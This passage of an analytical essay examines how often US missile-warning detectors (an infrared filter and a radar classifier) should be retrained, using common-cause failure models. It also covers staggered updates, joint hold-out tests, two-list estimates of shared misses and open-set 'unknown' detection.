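Suppose that each detector becomes stale once every ten years on average, so λ = 0.1. This rate and the results that follow from it are illustrative, because no public source gives a rate for real missile detectors. One detector retrained every year would be stale 5% of the time. Would two detectors retrained every three years do as well?

| Shared-failure fraction β | Both stale: yearly updates | Both stale: every three years | At least one stale: yearly updates | At least one stale: every three years |
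|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% | 3.0% | 9.7% | 27% |
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 4.9% | 8.8% | 25% |
| 0.3 | 1.7% | 6.0% | 8.3% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 8.3% | 7.4% | 22% |

If the detectors share no failures (β = 0), the pair does better than the single detector, because both are stale only 3.0% of the time. At β = 0.2, both are stale 4.9% of the time, with shared failures accounting for 3.0 percentage points, and the pair is only slightly better. Above a β of about 0.21, the pair does worse.

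This comparison favors the argument because it compares two old detectors with one newer one, but the United States already has both kinds of sensor. If it updated both detectors every three years instead of every year, joint staleness at β = 0.2 would rise from 1.2% to 4.9%.

The results for missing confirmation are much worse for the argument. If either detector is stale, it can fail to confirm an attack that uses a missile it doesn't recognise. Even with β = 0, the share of time in which at least one detector is stale rises from about 10% to 27%. A higher β lowers this figure slightly because the detectors' stale periods overlap more. The safety company exida explained the same effect to a customer puzzled that more shared failures seemed to improve a system in which every part had to work.

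It is hard to say whether β is likely to be below 0.2. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022) describes a method for scoring equipment in nuclear power plants. The worst score in every category gives β = 0.3, and the best scores in its table would give 0.001. But those scores are for physical equipment, not detectors that learn from examples. If half the missile types that were new to the infrared detector were also new to the radar detector, β would be about 0.5.

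The result also depends on λ. The 61508 Association warns that failure rates for similar components often differ from the norm by a factor of three in either direction, and the rate at which missile detectors become stale is surely less certain than that. If each detector became stale once in 30 years, the argument would hold for β up to 0.30. If each became stale three times a decade, the argument would fail even with no shared failures, because both detectors would be stale at the same time 14.5% of the time, compared with 13.6% for one detector retrained yearly.

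Tripling the interval triples the average length of a shared failure, so the argument also fails whenever β exceeds one third, whatever the value of λ. If the interval were five times as long, the limit on β would be one fifth.

### How well do detectors fit the formula?

The formula is an approximation, and it is less accurate at three-year intervals. Contini, Copelli and colleagues (2013), in *IEC 61508*, restrict similar equations to cases where λτ is below 0.1, but here it is 0.3. Without the approximation, joint staleness is 2.4% at β = 0, 4.5% at β = 0.2 and 5.5% at β = 0.3. The break-even point moves from 0.21 to 0.23, a much smaller change than the uncertainty about λ would produce.

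A more important difference is that a stuck valve fails whenever anyone needs it, while a stale detector fails only on missiles it doesn't recognise. Suppose the infrared detector doesn't recognise missile type A and the radar detector doesn't recognise type B. The formula counts both detectors as stale, but radar would still detect A and infrared would still detect B. If an attacker used both types together, each would lack one confirmation, but officers would still get some warning of both. A missile type gets past both detectors only if neither recognises it. In this respect the formula understates the protection a second sensor gives, and counting only these shared failures would move the break-even point to one third.

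The case for retraining less often is also stronger if radar warning relies only on trajectories, because the radar and infrared detectors then couldn't both be stale at the same time for ordinary ballistic missiles. But retraining every three years would still leave the infrared detector stale 15% of the time, and an attack with the new missile could still go unconfirmed.

Other differences between valves and detectors make the formula overstate the case for retraining less often. Valves fail at random, whereas a government knows when it has fielded a new missile and can choose when to use it. The average share of time that both detectors are stale is therefore less reassuring than the equivalent figure would be in a factory. Even for systems with no adversary, Contini and colleagues recommend checking the peak as well, because a system with a good average can spend part of each interval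 below the required standard. With β = 0.2, the chance that both detectors are stale reaches about 12% just before a three-yearly update, compared with a peak of 10% for one detector retrained yearly.

The formula also assumes that every test finds every fault and introduces no new ones. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, call such assumptions unrealistic but sometimes "realistic enough". They are least realistic for a missile that engineers don't know about, since retraining on the old data won't add examples of it. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015) includes a category of faults that periodic tests miss and that show up only during a real demand, which in missile warning would be an attack.

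If one new missile type in ten stayed secret for ten years, and neither detector was trained on it, both detectors would be outdated about 5% of the time on average over the decade, whether engineers retrained them every year or every three years. Hidden missiles therefore weaken the case for frequent retraining and the case for relying on the second sensor equally.

### Alternating the updates

The United States could reduce joint staleness without scheduling extra updates by retraining the two detectors at different times, which safety engineers call staggered testing. If each detector were retrained every three years, the radar detector would get its new version 18 months after the infrared detector.

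Alternation helps with independent staleness because the two detectors are never both at their oldest. Contini and colleagues calculate that it cuts this part to 0.625 of its former value. It also cuts the shared part roughly in half. A missile that is new to both detectors leaves both stale only until the next update of either one, which is nine months away on average instead of 18. With β = 0.2:

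0.625 × 1.92% + 0.5 × 3.0% = 2.7%

Joint staleness therefore falls from 4.9% to about 2.7%, and its peak from 12% to about 6%. That is a large improvement for a change of schedule, and the pair does much better than one detector retrained yearly.

Staggering the retraining does not by itself help with missing confirmations. After the infrared detector learns to recognise the new missile, the radar detector may remain stale for another 18 months. The share of time with at least one stale detector would rise slightly, from 25% to 27%. The 61508 Association recommends that when a staggered test finds a fault in one unit, engineers should immediately test all the others for the same fault. If each team checked its own detector whenever the other team added a new missile, and updated it immediately if it lacked that missile too, the share would fall to about 24%.

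The benefit of alternation also depends heavily on how much each update fixes. Contini and colleagues found that, leaving shared failures aside, alternation reduced joint failure by 38% when tests found every fault, but by only 16% when they found 90% of faults and by less than 5% when they found 70%. If both teams lack intelligence about a missile, having one of them update sooner makes no difference.

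The infrared filter and the radar classifier belong to separate programmes, so their updates may already fall at different times. A common schedule would lose the benefit of alternating them, even if testers found it more convenient. The 21st Space Wing told its sites to combine maintenance where possible to limit downtime, which is sensible for work on a single radar but does not justify updating both kinds of sensor together.

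### When an update adds a fault

The risk of a bad update is a legitimate reason to delay retraining. NORAD's software fix of June 1980, for example, failed to stop the false messages. A retrained detector could become worse at recognising some familiar missiles while learning to recognise a new one.

Suppose each update has a fixed chance *q* of introducing a fault, and engineers take *d* years to find and remove it. One detector is then stale or faulty for about this share of the time:

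λτ/2 + *qd*/τ

The first part grows with the interval, and the second shrinks because there are fewer updates. The total is lowest when:

best interval = √(2*qd* / λ)

The table assumes that λ is still 0.1 and that engineers need six months to remove a fault.

| Chance that an update adds a fault | Best interval | Stale or faulty: yearly updates | Stale or faulty: every three years |
|---|---|---|---|
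| 5% | 8 months | 7.5% | 15.8% |
| 10% | 1 year | 10% | 16.7% |
| 20% | 17 months | 15% | 18.3% |
| 30% | 21 months | 20% | 20% |

Updating every three years is better than updating every year only if more than 30% of updates introduce a fault. A programme with that record would do better to improve its testing than to update less often. If nobody found the faults and each one lasted until the next version, the share of time with a faulty detector would be *q* whatever the interval between updates.

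This calculation treats a month with a faulty detector as no worse than a month with a stale one, which may understate the harm of a fault. A stale detector still recognises old missiles, while a faulty one might miss the most common missile in a rival's arsenal. If a month with a faulty detector were ten times as bad, a 5% chance of a fault would make the best retraining interval about 2.2 years. This is a serious argument for retraining less often, but it applies equally to a country with only one sensor.

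A second sensor makes a bad update less dangerous, at least if the same fault doesn't affect both detectors. Alternating the updates also helps here, because when one detector receives a new version, the other's version has been in use for at least 18 months. So the second sensor can also be a reason to update more readily, because it gives some protection while engineers find out whether the new version works.

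The same calculation can include recertification. Suppose officials consider one update, including the risk of a fault, as bad as having a detector stale for 18 days. The best interval between updates for a single detector is then one year. For three years to be the best interval, they would have to consider one update as bad as more than five months of staleness.

With two detectors, the answer depends mainly on which error they want to avoid:

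| What officials want to avoid | Best interval if an update costs as much as 18 stale days |
|---|---|
| A stale detector, when there is only one | 1 year |
| Both detectors stale, β = 0 | 2.5 years |
| Both detectors stale, β = 0.2 | 2.3 years |
| At least one detector stale | About 1 year |

The second and third rows give the best argument for retraining less often. If officials care only about losing both sensors, adding a second detector can more than double the best interval between updates, even if the sensors share some failures. But if they care about missing confirmations, a second detector doubles both the number of updates and the staleness, so the best interval hardly changes.

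### Updating when a new missile appears

Engineers could update a detector when a foreign test flight or a reliable intelligence report reveals a missile that the detector may not recognise, rather than on the fixed schedule that both sides of the argument have assumed so far. This would avoid most updates that add nothing important.

A fair comparison of the policies has to include the time needed to prepare and certify a new version. The 61508 Association distinguishes between faults that people notice at once and faults found only at the next scheduled test. A fault noticed at once lasts only as long as the repair, so the average fraction of time it is present is λ multiplied by the repair time. A fault found at a scheduled test also goes unnoticed for half the test interval on average, so λ is multiplied by the sum of the repair time and half the test interval.

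Suppose that engineers notice each new missile as soon as it enters service and that a new version takes six months to prepare and certify. With λ = 0.1 and β = 0.2, the formulas give these results:

| Policy | Updates per detector in ten years | One detector stale | Both stale | At least one stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year | 10 | 10% | 2.7% | 17% |
| Every three years | 3.3 | 20% | 7.0% | 33% |
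| When a new missile appears | 1 | 5% | 1.2% | 9% |

The yearly figures are higher than before because they now include the six months of preparation. Updates triggered by a new missile give the lowest staleness and the fewest recertifications. In practice there would be more than one update a decade, since engineers would also respond to some missiles that the old detector could have recognised. If two out of every three updates were unnecessary, there would still be only three in ten years, about as many as under the three-year calendar.

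The advantage of triggered updates depends on noticing the new missile. If a country kept a new type secret for a year after fielding it, the detectors would be outdated for that year under every policy, because a scheduled update cannot include an unknown missile either. Once the missile was discovered, a triggered update would still arrive sooner than most scheduled ones.

Another benefit is that officers would know about the gap. Lundteigen and Rausand separate known unavailability, when people know that equipment isn't working, from unknown unavailability, when they don't. An infrared detector waiting for an update can still mislead people who trust it. If officers know that it may reject a particular new missile, they can take a radar report without infrared confirmation more seriously.

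New missiles may appear during a crisis or war, so a triggered update may be needed when commanders are least willing to take a sensor offline for testing. A rushed update is also more likely to contain a fault. The flat file planned for the radar classifier could save time, but someone would still have to test each new entry.

Some changes are also too gradual to trigger an update. A satellite's sensor may slowly lose sensitivity, or the background of harmless events may shift a little each year. Scheduled updates would catch these changes, so it makes sense to keep them as a backstop, perhaps every two or three years and alternating between the two detectors. Scheduled updates can be this infrequent only if someone is responsible for watching for new missiles and has the authority to start an update when one appears. Engineers should then check both detectors against the new missile, whichever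 sensor recorded it first.

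## How could one test whether both detectors share a blind spot?

Engineers could leave one missile type out of both detectors' training data, then check whether both fail to recognise it. Repeating this with a few dozen types could show that the detectors share many failures, but showing that joint failures are very rare would take hundreds of unrelated types. No public document appears to describe such a test of the infrared filter and the radar classifier together.

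### Hiding a missile type from both detectors

A joint test would have five steps:

1. Choose a missile type and remove all recordings and simulations of it from both training sets, along with close variants.
2. Retrain both detectors on the remaining data, and set their cut-offs without using the hidden type.
3. Run both detectors on the same flights of the hidden type, one on the infrared data and the other on the radar data.
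4. Count the flights that each detector misses and the flights that both miss.
5. Put the type back, hide another one, and repeat until each type has had its turn.

Removing the variants matters because a detector trained on a missile with the same first stage would recognize the hidden type more easily than a truly new one. A stricter test would hide every type that entered service after a certain year, because a detector last trained in that year would lack those types. The flat file planned for the radar classifier might make it easy to delete an entry, but engineers would still have to retrain the learned part.

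Testing each detector separately cannot reveal β, the share of one detector's failures that also affect the other. Suppose engineers hide 20 types in turn, and each detector misses six of them:

| Missed by infrared | Missed by radar | Missed by both | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 1 |

Testing each detector separately would give the same result in all three cases. If the misses were independent, the detectors would miss about 1.8 types in common, for a β of 0.3. A type that both miss counts towards β even if its plume confuses one detector and its radar return confuses the other for unrelated reasons, because one new missile has still made both detectors outdated. A low β therefore requires the radar detector to recognise most of the missiles that the infrared detector misses, not just to make independent errors.

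The test should also include difficult flights, such as those with an unusual path or a partly obscured plume. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that failures of separately generated programs were even more strongly correlated on edge cases than on ordinary inputs. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) measured how much failures overlapped between each pair of 14 AI models, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average overlap was 0.17 on clean inputs but 0.49 when all three types of input were corrupted most strongly. Detectors that look nearly independent on clean recordings may be much less independent on difficult flights.

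### Do warning radars see enough foreign tests?

A joint test needs infrared and radar data from the same missile flight, and the radar data are probably much scarcer. According to a U.S. Department of Defense fact sheet, a scanning sensor on the SBIRS satellites continuously monitors the whole Earth for missile launches. A ground radar can detect only missiles that rise above its horizon.

For example, a missile launched from Semnan in northern Iran would start about 4,700 km from the warning radar in Britain. It would have to climb roughly 2,200 km to rise above that radar's horizon, but a missile with a range of 2,000 km normally peaks at about 500 km, so the radar would never detect it.

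The radars can probably detect more of Russia's intercontinental tests. A flight from Plesetsk in north-western Russia to the Kamchatka peninsula peaks at an altitude of roughly 1,100 km, about 3,300 km from the Greenland radar. An object at that altitude is above the radar's horizon out to about 3,500 km, so the missile might be in view briefly. The Alaskan radar should be able to view part of the descent. These are rough independent estimates, and they ignore the limits on how low each radar searches.

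Reports from DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees weapons testing, hint at the same difference but give no count. DOT&E's *Sensors* articles for fiscal year 2011 and for 2014 both say that the infrared satellites observed "domestic and foreign launch events", while the 2014 article says only that the warning radars observed "targets of opportunity". That wording is weak evidence, because the 2014 summary also uses "targets of opportunity" for domestic and foreign launches.

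The evidence is clearer that the radars took part in few American tests. In 2014 DOT&E reported that the Greenland and British radars had not participated realistically in any interceptor test, because of their locations and the directions they face. DOT&E's *Sensors* for 2019 lists SBIRS as a participant in all four of that year's Air Force intercontinental missile tests but lists none of the warning radars.

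A flight test in June 2025 did provide real radar data. The Missile Defense Agency launched a target resembling an intercontinental missile from an aircraft over the northern Pacific. Hair (2025), in *Long Range Discrimination Radar (LRDR) successfully tracks ballistic missile during test (FTX-26a)*, reports that the new Alaskan radar and an Upgraded Early Warning Radar both tracked it. This was the new radar's first flight test against a live target of this kind.

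Warning radars almost certainly observe far fewer foreign tests than satellites do, although the gap may be smaller for the Russian missiles that matter most to attack warning. If the radar classifier has less real data, it must depend more on simulations. A test of both detectors together would also have to use simulations, at least for missiles that no warning radar has tracked.

### When the test repeats the library's mistake

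A simulated test can miss the error it is meant to find. If both detectors have learned a wrong burn time from a threat library, a test that uses the same library will simulate the same wrong burn time, and both will pass. Leaving the missile out of the training data would not help, because the test data would still contain the mistake.

One plausible common source of such errors is a catalogue that the US National Air and Space Intelligence Center keeps of the infrared and electromagnetic signatures of aircraft, missiles and other equipment. CSIS's *Space-based Infrared System (SBIRS)* describes the catalogue but does not say whether engineers used it to build either detector.

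DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, has said since 2021 that adversaries develop missiles faster than the Missile Defense Agency develops targets and detailed threat models to represent them, which leaves simulated threats out of date. Its assessment for fiscal year 2025, *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, repeats this point. The assessment also found large gaps in accreditation, the formal approval of a simulation for a particular use, though the pace of approvals had increased.

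This affects the radar classifier directly. According to DOT&E, an operational test of the upgraded software at the Alaskan radar in April and May 2025 used modelling and simulation. DOT&E's public entry gives no results and does not specify which missiles the testers simulated.

Testers still need simulation because live testing of every combat scenario is "simply not feasible", according to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). But they sometimes refuse to rely on a simulation. After a 2024 assessment of a new Army air-defence radar, DOT&E drew no conclusion about the radar's performance against tactical ballistic missiles because the simulation's accreditation was not valid for the test.

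Testers could vary the simulated missile instead of relying on a single description. DOT&E recommends "parametric" threats, which let testers change a missile's characteristics methodically. For a joint test, engineers could vary the burn time from one minute to four, change the size of the radar return and flatten the flight path, then record which combinations each detector misses. Any combination that both miss would be a shared blind spot, whether or not the library includes a missile with those characteristics.

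This works only for features that the simulation can vary. If its model of plume chemistry were wrong, every simulated version of the missile would have the same error. Engineers could reduce that risk by asking a separate team to build the test simulations from different data and reserving some real recordings for testing. DOT&E wants realistic flight tests to supply data for checking the models.

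### How many missile types would be enough?

The calculation that limited the infrared filter's clean result on roughly 83 real tracks applies here too, but each trial has to be a different missile type. To claim with 95% confidence that both detectors miss fewer than 1% of new types, engineers need to test *n* independent types without a joint miss, where:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ 299

No public source seems to count how many new types appear each year. The table assumes five, which is probably generous:

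| Joint miss rate to rule out | Types needed with no joint miss | Time for that many new types to appear |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 60 years |
| 5% | 59 | 12 years |
| 10% | 29 | 6 years |
| 20% | 14 | 3 years |

If the detectors jointly missed even one type, the 1% claim would require 473 types instead of 299.

There are many more launches than types. Futurism quotes a Lockheed Martin executive as saying that more than 1,000 ballistic missiles are launched worldwide each year. The Space Force's 2023 figures imply only about 60 real events a year. The two counts may differ because they include different missiles or because the number of launches varies so much from year to year. At 1,000 a year, 300 launches would occur in less than four months.

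But repeated launches of one type are not independent trials, since detectors that don't recognise the missile will probably miss it every time. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, use a standard formula to estimate how much independent information a group of correlated results contains:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between results. Hossain and colleagues applied the formula to ten AI judges that chose the better of two answers. The ten judges were five models, each prompted in two different ways. Their errors had an average correlation of about 0.21, so the ten provided only as much information as 3.5 independent judges.

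The correlation between launches of one missile type would probably be much higher. If it were 0.8, then 20 launches would count as 1.2 independent trials. A test with 20 launches of each of 15 types would include 300 launches but count as only about 19 independent trials, enough to rule out a joint miss rate above about 15%.

A smaller test could still help decide whether to retrain, which depends on whether β exceeds the break-even value of about 0.2. That is much easier to determine than whether joint misses are rarer than 1%. Suppose engineers hide 20 types and infrared misses eight. If radar also misses five of those eight, that would be strong evidence against a β as low as 0.2, since an overlap that large would occur only about 1% of the time if β were 0.2.

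Showing that β is below 0.2 would take more work, because radar would have to recognise all of at least 14 types that infrared missed. If infrared misses 40% of hidden types, engineers would need to hide about 35. There may be enough existing missiles to do this, but many are variants of each other and would not count as separate trials. Rivals' next missiles may also differ from older ones, so even if radar missed none, the evidence would be weaker than the calculation suggests.

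### What can disagreement reveal?

Once the detectors are in service, engineers can monitor how often they disagree. If each detector independently misses 2% of launches and both sensors can observe 50 launches a year, radar should report about one launch a year that infrared misses. Three such launches in a month, all of the same type of missile, would be a good reason to check the infrared detector.

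The comparison of the two detectors must exclude launches that only one sensor could observe. Otherwise, an Iranian test below the British radar's horizon would look like a radar error. When the detectors disagree, someone also has to establish which was right, since an infrared report without a radar report could be a fire. If both detectors make the same mistake, they agree, so monitoring shows nothing unusual.

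Wildlife biologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many animals they failed to count. They compare two separate counts and use the overlap to estimate the total. Suppose infrared reports 90 launches, radar reports 80, and 75 appear on both lists. Infrared detected 75 of radar's 80 launches, or 93.75%. If it detected the same share of all launches, the total would be:

90 × 80 / 75 = 96

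The two lists contain 90 + 80 − 75 = 95 different launches, so the estimate implies that one escaped both detectors.

This estimate assumes that a launch missed by radar is no harder for infrared to detect than any other. If the same launches are hard for both, more will have escaped both detectors than the estimate indicates. Even if twenty had escaped both, the numbers on the two lists could be the same, and the estimate would still be one.

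The two-list method can greatly underestimate shared misses when both detectors are outdated. In the earlier example, 5% of missiles were novel to both detectors, and each detector missed 60% of those. About 180 of every 10,000 launches would escape both detectors, but the method would estimate about two. Its estimate is therefore a useful minimum when errors are positively correlated, but a low estimate is not evidence that the detectors have no shared blind spot.

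Mistakes in matching reports can instead raise the estimate. If staff failed to link the two detectors' reports of five launches, the overlap would fall from 75 to 70 and the estimated total would rise to about 103.

Adding a very different kind of detector would make disagreement more informative. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading AI models from different companies, but only 0.07 between leading models and smaller open ones. Adding five of the smaller models to six leading ones doubled the independent information, from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. However, a vote among three of the leading models was right slightly more often than a vote among the mixed group (93.3% against 91.5%).

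In missile warning, engineers could similarly run a simple hand-written trajectory check beside the learned radar classifier. The check might be too crude to replace the classifier, but disagreement between the two could reveal an outdated rule that the infrared detector shares.

### Evidence from outside the two detectors

A more direct check would use a list of launches known from other sources. Staff could count how many launches neither detector reported, among those that both sensors should have observed. If the list contained 40 such launches, all independent, and at least one detector reported each of them, the rate at which both detectors miss a launch could still be as high as about 7%. Hossain and colleagues recommend a similar approach for AI judges, using a small set of examples with trusted answers to find the mistakes the judges share.

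American launches are the easiest to include in a test. Hayes quotes definitions in Strategic Command's instruction that sort domestic and cooperative launches by whether the sensors will probably detect them and whether they could become reportable events. If both detectors missed a launch they should have detected, staff would know at once. Research rockets have their own category because detection is possible but not expected. These rockets could help test for false confirmations like the one the Norwegian rocket of 1995 might have caused.

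Both detectors have been trained on most American missiles, but a new missile could provide a real example of a type missing from their training data. Engineers would keep its design data out of both training sets, then run the existing detectors on data from its first flight. The Missile Defense Agency already collects data at some suitable tests. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, reports that the agency joined Army and Navy hypersonic flights in December 2024 and April 2025 to record how the missiles appear to sensors. The main difficulty would be getting the flight within view of a warning radar.

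Foreign tests are more valuable because they involve the missiles that the detectors need to recognise. Staff can use launch notices to know when to look. Countries normally announce space launches in advance, and the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missiles. If an announced launch went ahead in view of both sensors and neither detector reported it, that would be strong evidence of a shared blind spot. But a government that wanted to conceal a new missile could test it on a range that radars could not observe, or not test it at all.

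Intelligence agencies could add unannounced launches to the list. They might learn of a test from a missile's intercepted radio signals, photographs of the launch site or reports from people involved. Staff would need to record the source of each entry, because one that came from the infrared satellites would not be an independent check on the infrared detector.

Nuclear detonation sensors would provide the clearest evidence, because an explosion with no earlier missile report would show that warning had failed. But that evidence would come only after an attack, too late to help estimate β.

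### Detectors that can answer "unknown"

A detector would be safer if it could report that an event resembled nothing in its training data. Researchers call this open-set recognition. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey of the field, warns that unfamiliar images can receive high confidence scores, so a detector that labels events unknown only when its confidence is low could miss some unfamiliar events.

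An alternative is to measure how far an event lies from everything familiar. *Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics* (2026) describes such a detector for drones' radio signals. The software converts each signal into a list of numbers, calculates the average and spread for each known type of drone, and measures the new signal's distance from each average. It then finds the nearest type and calls the signal unknown if:

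distance ≥ average distance within that type + 3 standard deviations

The software collects the unknown signals and groups similar ones into possible new types. In missile warning, such a group could alert engineers to a new missile before anyone has identified it.

If the distances followed a normal distribution, this rule would mislabel about one familiar event in 740 as unknown. The Space Force reported 6,500 potential missile events a month in 2023. At that rate, the rule would produce about nine mistaken flags a month, which seems manageable. But real data may not follow a normal distribution, and new satellites could produce many unfamiliar but harmless events.

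Recent radar results are encouraging but limited. *JointHRRP-Net* (2026) presents software that recognises targets from radar range profiles, which show how strongly different parts of an object reflect along the radar's line of sight. The software separated known from unknown targets better than competing designs, even under jamming. But the measured data used to test target recognition had only three classes, far fewer than a missile-warning system would need. Outperforming other designs also does not show that the error rate is low enough for nuclear warning.

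Even an imperfect "unknown" answer could expose many shared failures. In the earlier example, each detector missed 60% of novel missiles, and both missed 36%. If each flagged half of its misses as unknown, and the flags were independent, both would miss 9% of novel missiles without either flagging them. If they always flagged the same missiles, the figure would be 18%. A joint hold-out test could measure this by recording "unknown" separately from "missile" and "not a missile".

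An "unknown" answer should not count as confirmation of an attack, or every strange but harmless event would bring the system closer to a false alarm. It could instead prompt officers to check the other sensor's data, including rejected tracks. Two "unknown" answers for the same place and time would deserve particular attention.

This method is least useful for a new missile that closely resembles something harmless. A missile with a short, low burn may fall well within the range of past false tracks, and an orbital weapon may look just like a satellite. Neither would be far enough from the familiar examples to be flagged. A lower distance limit would catch some of these missiles, but it would also flag many more ordinary events as unknown.
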